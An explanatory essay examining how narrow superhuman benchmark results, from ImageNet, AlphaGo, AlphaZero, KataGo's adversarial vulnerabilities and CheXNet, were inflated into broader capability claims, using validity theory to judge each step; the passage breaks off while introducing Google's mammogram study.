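# How narrow superhuman benchmark results get inflated into general capability claims

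## What does a benchmark score measure, and what must be true for it to show a wider ability?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with one another or with people. In MNIST, a simple example, a system has to name the handwritten digit in each of a set of small grey images, and its score is the share it gets right. Developers train the system on one part of the data, the training set, and score it on another, the test set, which should not have been used in training. If test questions or answers appear in the training data (researchers call this contamination), a high score may reflect little more than memorization.

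A human baseline is the score of a particular group of people who took the same test as the system under stated conditions. A system that scores above it has a superhuman result on that benchmark, but that result alone doesn't show how well the system does other tasks, which is what most readers care about. A capability claim is a statement about what a system can do beyond the items in its test. Making such claims is reasonable, since a test would be useless if nobody could generalise from it. The problem is claim inflation, in which a claim grows wider than the measurement supports somewhere between the paper and the public.

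Benchmarks were introduced partly to curb inflated claims about machine intelligence. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace them to the late 1980s. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had spent years funding research that made grand promises, and it wanted to know whether anything had improved. It chose narrow problems, public data and scores on examples that the competitors had not seen. Freiesleben and Zezulka find it ironic that researchers now use such scores to make claims about general capabilities again.

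### Validity

Psychologists ran into the same difficulty with intelligence tests. A tester can't observe reasoning directly, only answers to questions. The unobservable trait is called a "construct", and construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its users say it measures. Cronbach and Meehl gave the idea its modern form in 1955, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) applies it to AI. External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other data, places, users and conditions. For example, a spelling test lacks construct validity if it is sold as an intelligence test. Even if it measures spelling well, it may lack external validity if only schoolchildren in one city have taken it.

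*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes several forms of evidence for construct validity. The items should cover the whole ability, not just the part that is easy to score. Scores should correlate with an outside standard, such as later success at the work, and with scores on tests of related abilities, but not with scores on tests of unrelated ones. AI benchmarks rarely come with such evidence. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that of the 445 language-model benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, more than half used a contested definition of the concept they were meant to measure, or no definition at all. This lack of evidence is hard to fix because anyone who checks a new benchmark against an old one may be checking it against something invalid, as *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) points out.

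It helps to ask whether a particular conclusion drawn from a test is valid, rather than whether the test itself is. In *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, a talk on AI evaluation, Reuel uses the example of GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Anthropic had reported a score of 87% for its model Claude Opus 4.5, as a measure of graduate-level reasoning. From that one score, a developer might conclude that the model reasons like a graduate student, one customer that it can write a research paper, and another that it can help with high-school homework. Reuel doubts even the developer's conclusion, because the questions cover only three sciences and a model may be able to pick the right option without reasoning.

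The measurement theorist Michael Kane developed the argument-based account of validity, which Freiesleben and Zezulka apply to machine learning. They write it as M ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurement M, together with further assumptions A, implies the inference I. Someone using a score first states the intended conclusion and lists the assumptions that would make it follow. They then collect evidence for and against each assumption and limit the conclusion to what the evidence supports. A more abstract conclusion requires a longer and more demanding list of assumptions. Kane compares the assumptions to the spans of a bridge, where one failed span can make the whole bridge fail, however sound the others are.

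Low scores need the same scrutiny as high ones. In 2017 sociologists ran a contest, the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 submitted models tried to predict how children's lives stood at age 15. The best model scored 0.19 for school grades, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The low score may reflect limits in the data, which covered only 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables. Later interviews also found influences that no survey question had recorded, such as one child's strong network of support outside the immediate family. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore conclude only that prediction is likely to be poor with the data usually available, not that lives are unpredictable.

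### Five claims from one score

A score can serve as evidence for at least five claims, each wider than the one before.

| The claim is about | What it says | What it newly assumes | What would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| These items | The system outscored these people on this test | The answer key is right, both sides played by comparable rules, and the gap exceeds chance | Audits of the answer key, margins of error, a full description of the human baseline |
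| The task | The system is better at this kind of problem | The items are a fair and unseen sample of the task, and the scoring rule rewards doing it well | Fresh test sets, other datasets, other scoring rules |
| The field | The system is better at vision, medicine or law | The task can stand in for the field's other tasks | Scores on those other tasks, and an account of which abilities the field requires |
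| The job | The system does the work better, or makes the people who do it better | Performance survives real users, untidy inputs and costly mistakes | Deployment evidence, such as field experiments and randomised controlled trials |
| General ability | The system is more intelligent | One ability underlies performance in very different fields, and the test picks it up | Correct predictions about new and dissimilar tasks, and a theory of the ability |

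Freiesleben and Zezulka divide the claims a little differently, but in their division too, support for a narrow claim does not automatically extend to the wider one. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) is about what justifies linking two such claims. Suppose a test tracks reasoning among language models, and reasoning predicts success at work among human graduates. It doesn't follow that the test predicts which language model will succeed at work.

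A randomised controlled trial, which assigns people or tasks by chance to work with or without a tool, can support a claim about the tool's effect on a job directly, regardless of any benchmark score. But the effect may not appear with other workers, organisations or versions of the system. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats this as a separate question from whether access to AI caused the difference in the study.

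### A worked example: ImageNet in 2015

The claim that computers had overtaken people at recognising images is a good example because other researchers later checked so much of it. The systems involved are long obsolete, and they do not establish what vision models can do in 2026.

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Its yearly contest used 1,000 categories, including dog breeds and letter openers, and counted an answer as wrong only if all five allowed guesses missed the label. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, by He, Zhang and colleagues, reported an error rate of 4.94% on the contest's 100,000 test images, compared with a human figure of 5.1%. That result came from six neural networks combined. The best single network had an error rate of 5.71% on a separate set of images, which is worse than the human figure.

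The 5.1% human error rate came from one person. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how an annotator practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 from the test set at about one a minute, scrolling through a list of all 1,000 categories with 13 sample pictures beside each. A second annotator practised on only 100 images, labelled 258, and got 12.0% wrong. GoogLeNet, the 2014 contest winner, got 5.8% wrong on the same 258 images, so it was already superhuman by that baseline. The organisers also tried counting an image as correct if either annotator had it right. On the 204 images that both had labelled, this gave a human error rate of 2.4%, about half the rate that He and colleagues later achieved, though it also gave the humans ten guesses per image between them.

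So even the narrowest claim, which covers only these items, is shaky. The gap of 0.16 percentage points amounts to two or three pictures out of 1,500, while the 95% margin of error on the human figure is about 1.1 points either way. The answer key also contains errors, at a rate larger than the gap by either of two estimates. Russakovsky and colleagues judged 0.3% of their sample to be mislabelled, whereas *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) puts label errors in ImageNet's validation images at close to 20%. Much of that difference probably comes from how strictly one treats pictures that fit several labels.

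The annotator and GoogLeNet also made different kinds of mistakes. Of the annotator's errors, 37% came from confusing similar categories (the dataset has more than 120 breeds of dog) and another 24% from not realising that the right category was on the list. Many of GoogLeNet's errors occurred because the object was small or thin, which never caused the annotator to make a mistake. A good part of the human's deficit therefore came from not knowing dog breeds and not remembering a long list, which most people wouldn't consider failures of vision.

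The next claim is that the models were good at classifying photographs in general, not just those in the test set. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by recreating the test set with new images. They gathered 10,000 pictures from the same photo-sharing site and a similar period, using crowd workers to select them under closely matched instructions. Every model did worse on the new images, with first-guess accuracy falling by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model dropped from 83% to 72% on its first guess and from 96% to 90% with five guesses, roughly the level of the 2013 contest winner.

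The order of the models, however, hardly changed. Accuracy on the new set was close to 1.11 times accuracy on the old one, minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. The newest models tended to lose less accuracy than older ones. They should have lost the most if researchers had merely been tuning their systems to the old pictures, so the progress was real. But Recht and colleagues found that the absolute scores depended heavily on which correctly labelled pictures went into the test. By favouring images that more of the crowd workers had selected, they could turn an average loss of 12 points into a gain of 2.

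Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a statistical bias in how the replication had matched new pictures to old. Correcting for it left only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained, which suggests that the new test was harder. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, had five trained people take both tests, scored against labels that allowed for several correct answers. The five people did equally well on the old and new pictures, while all the models did worse on the new ones, so the added difficulty affected the models but not these people. In this more careful comparison, only models from 2020, five years after the announcement, matched the best human, and people still led by 4% on the old images of everyday objects and by 10% on the new ones.

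This especially weakens comparisons with humans. Models keep their ranking when the pictures change because they all become less accurate together. People's accuracy doesn't fall with the models', so a verdict of "better than humans" can flip. Freiesleben and Zezulka come to a similar view of ImageNet's scores, which they see as good evidence about which models classify images better than others, but weak evidence about how often any of them will be wrong on other images.

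The contest's own results showed how little one task could represent computer vision as a whole. Using the best entry for each object category from 2012 to 2014, Russakovsky and colleagues report 94.6% accuracy at naming the object in a picture and 81.5% at also marking where it was. For finding every object of the listed kinds, they report 44.7% average precision, which is a stricter measure. Kaiming He and colleagues wrote that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general, and that machines still made obvious errors in cases trivial for people. *Microsoft Researchers’ Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone* (Eckel, 2015), the company's announcement, repeated this caveat in the same passage that described the algorithm as "eclipsing human understanding".

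Nobody had measured performance on an actual job. Jian Sun, one of the researchers, said in the announcement that useful applications would need more training data and more real-world test scenarios. An error rate means little without knowing the consequences of an error. The computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff points out that 80% accuracy may be enough for sorting irises, but a person about to eat a wild mushroom wants 99% or better.

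### Can any dataset stand for general ability?

In January 2021, Microsoft announced that its language model DeBERTa had passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE, a collection of English-language tasks, and said that "surpassing human performance on SuperGLUE marks an important milestone toward general AI." Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, quote this as an example of a claim about general ability that they think no benchmark can support.

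The title of Raji and colleagues' paper comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms are an odd assortment, including one just for carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that a dataset presented as a test of "vision" or "language understanding" is also a finite collection, chosen by somebody for particular reasons and drawn from a particular place. GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, began with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues, which its makers narrowed down largely on practical grounds such as licensing and format. ImageNet took its categories from a dictionary-like database of English, and 45% of the images in its 2011 version came from the United States. In their view, adding more tasks would not solve the problem, because no list of tasks can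 cover everything.

People can draw sensible conclusions from a finite exam when it samples a definite body of problems or has a track record of predicting something else. A driving test does both. "General ability" has no agreed list of problems to sample from, so a benchmark score can be evidence of it only if it predicts performance on other tasks. It might, if models' scores on very different benchmarks share a common factor, because a narrow score could then carry information about distant tasks that the benchmark doesn't contain. Raji and colleagues would still deny that the benchmark measures general ability, and they recommend benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks, alongside other methods such as audits and error analysis. Freiesleben and Zezulka are more open to testing broad capabilities in language models. They think such tests can be useful, provided that someone supplies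 a theory of the capability and tests that theory too, and they admit that decades of research on human intelligence show how hard this is.

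## What did the wins at Go, chess and video games show?

Games make cleaner benchmarks than collections of photographs. The rules decide who has won, so scoring doesn't depend on an answer key that might contain errors, and a program can play thousands of games under fixed conditions. But people can still conclude far more from a win than the game tested. Many of the best-known examples come from DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014.

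### AlphaGo in the paper, the announcement and the press

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A player typically has about 250 legal moves, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every possibility. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, a program that uses two neural networks to narrow the search. The policy network proposes promising moves and was first trained to imitate strong human players, using about 30 million positions. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, based on games that an improved policy network played against itself. AlphaGo uses both networks to explore likely continuations, a method called Monte Carlo tree search, and then plays the move it has explored most.

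AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, with five seconds of computing per move. A larger version, running on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, then beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. Silver and colleagues concluded that AlphaGo "plays at the level of the strongest human players", but they hadn't tested it against those players. Fan was a 2-dan professional, and the top rank is 9 dan. Lee Sedol, a 9-dan player who was due to face AlphaGo in March 2016, rated the program at about 3 dan, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI wants to be the ultimate gamer, then cure cancer* (2016). AlphaGo went on to beat Lee, but DeepMind had kept training it in the meantime, so that win supports the claim only for a later version.

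The paper ended with the hope that human-level performance could be reached in other AI problems that had seemed intractable. Its reason was that tree search, an earlier advance in Go programming, had spread to planning and scheduling. On the day of publication, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, went further on Google's blog. In *AlphaGo*, Hassabis (2016) called the methods "general-purpose" and hoped that "one day they could be extended" to problems outside computer science, from climate modelling to disease analysis. Neither text reported a test on anything except Go. "General-purpose" was also a generous description of this version of AlphaGo, which had learned from human games and relied on the symmetry of the board and some hand-made features that encoded Go knowledge.

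Most same-day coverage kept the hedge. In *Game over?*, Le Roux (2016) wrote for the news agency AFP that the technology "may prove useful" for medical diagnostics and climate models, and Scientific American quoted Hassabis's hope almost in full. Business Insider's *A Google AI program just beat a human champion* added that experts saw a leap from a specific game to real-world problems, and ended with the computer scientist Martin Müller's remark, "It's not Skynet - it's a Go program."

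Other reports did widen the claim. Brueck's *Fortune* article, *Google’s AI Has Defeated a World-Class Chinese “Go” Player* (2016), kept the word "hopes" but described the general-purpose methods as "new computing power" and expanded disease analysis to diagnosing patients and planning their treatment. Li dropped the hedge in *AlphaGo AI from Google’s DeepMind lab can now beat a human*, writing that the techniques "can be used to solve actual real-world problems". The Next Web's headline in February mentioned curing cancer, although the article never mentions cancer. Hassabis also dropped the hedge in that article, which quotes him as saying that in the longer term the algorithm "will help scientists" with society's toughest problems.

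### A reusable method is not a generally able system

"General-purpose" can mean either that a training method will work on other problems if somebody trains a new system for each, or that a single trained system can do many things. AlphaGo's networks take in a Go position and output Go moves and a forecast of the winner, so AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui was no evidence that the trained system could do many things.

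DeepMind followed AlphaGo with AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go purely by playing against itself, without human games or hand-made Go features. AlphaZero, a more general version of that program, was good evidence for the first claim, at least within board games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, also removed the use of the Go board's symmetry, which chess and shogi lack. AlphaZero starts from random play and knows only the rules. For any position, its network gives a list of move probabilities p and a forecast v of the result. A tree search then uses p and v to look ahead, and it returns improved move probabilities π. Once the game is over and the result z is known (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win), training adjusts the network to reduce

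(z − v)² − π·log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the forecast towards what happened, and the second pulls the network's choice of moves towards what the search preferred. As the network improves, so does the search, which in turn gives the network something better to learn from.

AlphaZero's training method worked for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with almost identical settings. But DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, so the copy that mastered chess had not learned Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) blurred this in DeepMind's own summary, *AlphaZero*, by describing "a single system" that had taught itself all three games. They also acknowledged that AI systems often fail "when presented with even slightly modified tasks".

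Claims about how widely AlphaZero's method applies have both narrowed and broadened. The 2017 preprint referred to superhuman performance in "many challenging domains". The full study, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues), published in *Science* a year later, replaced "domains" with "games". The company's summary suggested that AlphaZero could master "potentially any perfect information game", meaning a game in which both players see everything. In March 2026, Hassabis (2026) wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* that it had taught itself "to master any 2-player perfect information game". This version omitted "potentially", although the examples were still Go, chess and shogi.

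The simple game of Nim casts doubt on the unhedged claim that AlphaZero's method can learn any game. Players take turns removing counters from one of several heaps, and in the usual version whoever takes the last counter wins. The right move depends on parity, meaning whether certain counts are odd or even. Parity is hard to learn from examples because changing one counter can flip the answer, so a partial pattern gives no hint. *Impartial Games (2022)* reports that an AlphaZero-style program built for Nim had significant difficulty learning it, especially on larger boards, though one such program can't prove that no amount of training would be enough.

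### The disputed chess match

The 2017 preprint compared AlphaZero with Stockfish, a leading chess program already far stronger than any person. In 100 games from the normal starting position, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It won 25 of those games with the white pieces, which move first. In a further 1,200 games that started from popular human openings, it won 290, drew 886 and lost 24.

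In *AlphaZero Chess*, Doggers published a detailed objection to the match from Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers. The match allowed exactly one minute per move, which disabled the code Stockfish uses to decide when to spend longer on a move. The version of Stockfish was a year old, ran on more parallel threads than anyone had properly tested, and had too little memory for storing positions. Romstad expected "much higher" numbers of draws under normal conditions. He also called AlphaZero's famous four hours of learning highly misleading, given the hardware involved. The training games were generated on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained that AlphaZero was using a supercomputer while Stockfish was on something like a laptop. That was true of the training, but in the match AlphaZero played on a single machine with four of the chips.

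Silver and colleagues answered most of this in the *Science* study. They gave each side three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and ran Stockfish on 44 processor cores, as in the computer chess world championship. Over 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won matches against the newest development version of Stockfish and a version with a strong library of openings. AlphaZero still beat Stockfish when it had only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

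Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84%. With draws counted as half a point, AlphaZero's share of the points fell from 64% to about 57%. The first match had therefore probably exaggerated AlphaZero's margin, but not produced the wrong winner. According to chess24, some enthusiasts had taken the flawed conditions to imply that Stockfish might still have won a fair match. Those flaws were a good reason to run a better match, which largely confirmed the original result.

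### Video games and their rules

The comparison with people is harder in a video game, because the program may be able to click faster or see more of the map. StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players build an economy and an army in real time. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three playable races, and placed above 99.8% of officially ranked players. Google DeepMind (2019) stated that AlphaStar played on the official server, using the same maps and conditions as people. DeepMind limited how fast it could act and gave it a camera view rather than the whole map at once.

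The 99.8% is AlphaStar's position in a ranking, not its win rate. AlphaStar was much better than almost everyone who plays, but the best professionals could still be better. A DeepMind tweet, quoted by the technology site Packt Hub, said the result came "without any game restrictions". The phrase refers to the rules of StarCraft, not to real-world strategy. The rules mattered more for OpenAI Five, which beat the reigning world champions at the team game Dota 2 in 2019. Players normally choose from a large roster of heroes with different abilities, but OpenAI Five played a version limited to a small part of that roster. It was superhuman at this restricted version, which differed from the game in which the champions had won their title.

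### How weak players beat a superhuman Go program

By the early 2020s, nobody seriously doubted that the best Go programs were superhuman. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program. KataGo trains by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. They built opponents, called adversaries, solely to beat it.

An adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training, it could also query KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's weights. Wang and colleagues kept KataGo fixed, had the adversary play it repeatedly, and trained the adversary only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo instead of copying it. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A new adversary would lose every game to a strong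 KataGo, so training began with early, weaker versions and moved on to stronger ones.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game with the adversary ahead under the scoring rules that KataGo had trained on. One could dismiss these wins as a technicality, since the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games once Wang and colleagues blocked early passing.

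Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the repaired KataGo, and it found a weakness in how KataGo plays. The adversary leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against an unmodified KataGo searching about 4,096 positions per move, a setting that Wang and colleagues estimate is much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

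Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned its strategy. Playing on a public server without computer help, Pelrine beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games, and also won after giving it nine free stones. Wang and colleagues write that a human professional with that head start would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since beaten several other top programs in the same way. KataGo was released in 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before the adversary found it.

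The adversaries beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but they are bad at Go and lose to human amateurs. A program that beats a strong player therefore won't necessarily beat weaker ones. This matters for AlphaZero too, because neither of its papers reports a match against people. Its superhuman status in chess is inferred from its wins over Stockfish, which beats people. That inference is reasonable for ordinary opponents, but it doesn't rule out some odd strategy that a person could learn and use to beat AlphaZero.

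### Average strength and worst-case strength

A program can be superhuman and still lose to a simple trick because ratings measure average strength. Average strength is the average of the program's win rates against all opponents, weighted by how often it meets each one, while worst-case strength is its lowest win rate against any opponent. If one in 10,000 of the opponents it meets knows the ring trick and always wins with it, the average falls by at most 0.01 percentage points, but the worst case drops to zero.

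Self-play mostly improves a program's average performance in the positions that its own style of play produces. In theory, an idealised form of self-play ends in a strategy that nobody can exploit, but real training explores only a tiny part of the game. A Go program that rarely builds rings of stones therefore gets little practice at defending them. Whether strong average performance is enough depends on the use. KataGo can satisfy a player who wants an analysis partner, but a bank with an automated trading system has to expect that someone will look for the system's weaknesses.

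KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. That stopped the existing adversary, but after further training the adversary's win rate rose back to 47%. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was training on more ring positions, which later versions of KataGo had received. The second was nine rounds in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other. The third was replacing KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small local patches, with a vision transformer, which has a quite different design.

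| Program attacked | Search per move (visits) | Newly trained adversary's win rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo with ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| The same, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
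| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The defences made attacks harder. One new adversary won 81% of its games against the nine-round program at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. But each defence stopped known attacks and failed against some new one, usually another version of the ring. Since changing the network's design didn't remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause. They suggest training against a more varied population of opponents, which is roughly how AlphaStar learned. The version of their study published in the AAAI conference proceedings in April 2025 also concludes that none of the three defences withstood adversaries trained specifically against them.

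The attacks refute the claim that a superhuman program is reliably better than people in every position, which is what many would assume "superhuman" means. A LessWrong post went further, concluding in its title that there are "(probably) no superhuman Go AIs". That goes too far if "superhuman" refers to a score against ordinary opponents, however strong, because KataGo's results against professionals still stand. Comparing worst cases is also unfair to the program, since nobody can stop a human champion from learning and play millions of practice games against them. But a human novice can learn to avoid the trap from a short explanation, whereas KataGo kept falling into variants of it after extensive training.

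### What did AlphaGo lead to?

Ten years after the match with Lee, DeepMind had achieved real scientific successes, and Hassabis credits AlphaGo with starting many of them. But he heads the company that built all of these systems, and his account groups systems that reuse AlphaGo's algorithms with others that only resemble it loosely or come from the same laboratory.

| Successor | Connection that Hassabis gives | Reuse of AlphaGo's method |
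|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | A generalisation of AlphaGo | Direct: tree search and learning from self-play |
| AlphaProof, which proves formal mathematical statements | AlphaZero's search and reinforcement learning, combined with language models | Direct |
| Gemini Deep Think, a reasoning mode of a general model | An approach "inspired by AlphaGo" | Possible, but he names no specific component |
| AlphaEvolve, which looks for better algorithms | It searches computer code as AlphaGo searched for moves | An analogy between two kinds of search |
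| AI co-scientist, which debates hypotheses | AlphaGo's "search and reasoning principles" | Loose |
| AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures | AlphaGo had shown that AI could handle a huge search space | None named |

AlphaProof is the best evidence for the hope in the 2016 paper. It succeeded at olympiad mathematics, which looks nothing like Go, but a computer can check a formal proof just as it can score a finished game, so a program can make millions of attempts and learn from reliable feedback. The method also spread well beyond DeepMind. The Go programs KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all use AlphaZero-style training, and KataGo's developer found ways to do it with far less computing power.

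AlphaFold 2 is the most famous of AlphaGo's successors and has the weakest technical link to it. Its predictions earned Hassabis and John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Hassabis introduces it as a continuation of AlphaGo, then says that DeepMind applied AlphaGo's approach to many "other" areas, implying that AlphaFold 2 used it too. But AlphaFold 2 learned mainly from protein structures that experimenters had already worked out, and it predicts a protein's shape from its amino-acid sequence and those of related proteins. It doesn't play against itself or run a tree search over moves. It could hardly have learned as AlphaGo did, because there is no simple rule for checking whether a real protein folds into a proposed structure.

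AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 both use deep neural networks, which were already in wide use, and both came from DeepMind. The shared laboratory may have mattered a great deal, since Hassabis writes that the win in Seoul convinced him the technology was ready for science, and a famous victory presumably helps with money and recruitment. It is hard to know whether DeepMind would have built AlphaFold 2 without AlphaGo. Hassabis also describes the company's scientific models as "highly specialized" and argues that deeper breakthroughs will need more general systems. DeepMind did contribute to the study of disease, as he had hoped in 2016, but AlphaFold 2 is poor evidence for the reason he gave then, that AlphaGo's own methods could be extended that far.

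## Did AI read medical scans better than radiologists?

To score an AI system on medical scans, researchers need a source for the right answers, such as the votes of radiologists (doctors who specialise in interpreting scans), a biopsy, or the patient's health a few years later. Scans have no equivalent of the rules of Go, which determine who has won. Reading images is also only part of a radiologist's work. Radiologists advise other doctors on which scan to order, carry out some procedures, and weigh what they see against the patient's history.

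In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Hinton was drawing a conclusion about a whole profession from a claim about reading images, and that conclusion needs much more evidence. Two studies soon seemed to support the claim about images.

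### CheXNet and pneumonia

The first came from Stanford. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) described a neural network that estimates the probability that a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. The researchers trained it on ChestX-ray14, a set of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients that the US National Institutes of Health had released less than two months earlier.

Four Stanford radiologists, with between 4 and 28 years of experience, labelled 420 of the X-rays for comparison with CheXNet. They saw only front views and had no patient information or earlier scans. Rajpurkar and colleagues cited research in which up to 15% of accurate diagnoses needed a side view, and they expected their set-up to give a conservative estimate of radiologists' performance. CheXNet worked under the same restrictions, so the comparison was even, but the human baseline came from radiologists who lacked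 much of what they normally use.

The radiologists being tested also supplied the right answers. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored each radiologist against the majority vote of the other three, and scored CheXNet against three radiologists at a time in the same way. They measured sensitivity, the share of pneumonia cases that a reader catches, and specificity, the share of other cases that a reader correctly clears. CheXNet only gives a probability, so someone has to choose the threshold above which an X-ray counts as positive. A lower threshold catches more pneumonia but raises more false alarms. Plotting sensitivity against the false alarm rate for every threshold gives a curve, and all four radiologists fell below CheXNet's. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that the model gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher probability than a random one without it. CheXNet's AUC was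 0.788, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

The final version of the preprint used a different measure, the F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of pneumonia cases correctly found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed cases. CheXNet scored 0.435, above the four radiologists' average of 0.387 but below the best of them, who scored 0.442. CheXNet's score and the radiologists' average are both low, equivalent to about 2.6 and 3.2 errors respectively for every pneumonia case correctly found. These "errors" are disagreements with other radiologists, so the scores partly reflect how often experts differ about pneumonia on an X-ray.

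The text of the university's announcement, Stanford News' *Stanford algorithm can diagnose pneumonia better than radiologists* (2017), was more careful than its headline. It compared CheXNet with "expert radiologists working alone" and explained that outperforming them meant agreeing more often with a majority vote of radiologists. But it left out the missing patient histories and side views. Andrew Ng, the study's senior author, asked on Twitter whether radiologists should worry about their jobs and wrote, as BigDATAwire (2017) reported, "We can now diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays better than radiologists." Two weeks later, the student newspaper, The Stanford Daily, widened "radiologists" to "doctors" in the headline *Stanford researchers’ algorithm diagnoses pneumonia better than doctors* (2017) and quoted Rajpurkar as saying, "We no longer need to rely on experts." Journalists added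 little to the inflation here, because the strongest statements came from the researchers.

Later criticism focused on the labels in ChestX-ray14, which software had extracted, with some mistakes, from radiologists' written reports. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), the radiologist Lauren Oakden-Rayner examined a sample of the images and judged only 50–60% of the pneumonia labels to be correct. The errors matter less for the comparison with the four radiologists, who had labelled those 420 images afresh, than for CheXNet's other headline result, record scores on all 14 of the dataset's findings. Rajpurkar and colleagues measured those scores against the original labels, so the records partly reflect how well the network reproduced the labelling software's output.

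A network can learn the wrong feature even from correctly labelled X-rays. One of the CheXNet preprint's examples of a collapsed lung shows a patient who already has a chest tube, which is the treatment for it. A network that learns to spot tubes will score well on such images but be of little use for undiagnosed patients. Pneumonia is also hard to label from an X-ray alone, because doctors diagnose it from symptoms and other tests as well. A panel that sees only the X-ray can judge whether a shadow looks like pneumonia, but it can't confirm that the patient has it.

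Largely the same team ran a better test a year later. *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018) compared a successor, CheXNeXt, with nine radiologists from three institutions, including three still in training. Three other radiologists, all chest specialists, supplied the reference answers. The team acknowledged the faulty labels and tried to correct them by having a first set of networks relabel the training images before it trained the final networks.

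On pneumonia, CheXNeXt's AUC was 0.851 and the radiologists' was 0.823, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model did better on one finding, atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), and worse on three, including emphysema, where it scored 0.704 against the radiologists' 0.911. The team described the two sides as performing equally well on the other ten findings. That is a little generous, because the margin of error for the difference on pneumonia ran from 0.087 in the radiologists' favour to 0.125 in the model's, so either could have been clearly better. This was still a strong result for a program that read all 420 images in a minute and a half, while the radiologists took four hours on average, but it fell short of the result Stanford had announced the year before.

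### Google's mammogram system

The second study appeared in *Nature* in January 2020. McKinney and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested a system that looks for breast cancer on mammograms. Their test sets came from 25,856 women in Britain and 3,097 in the United States. They determined who had cancer from biopsies and from diagnoses in the following years. This is a much better standard than a vote, because it can show that everyone who looked at a scan was wrong.

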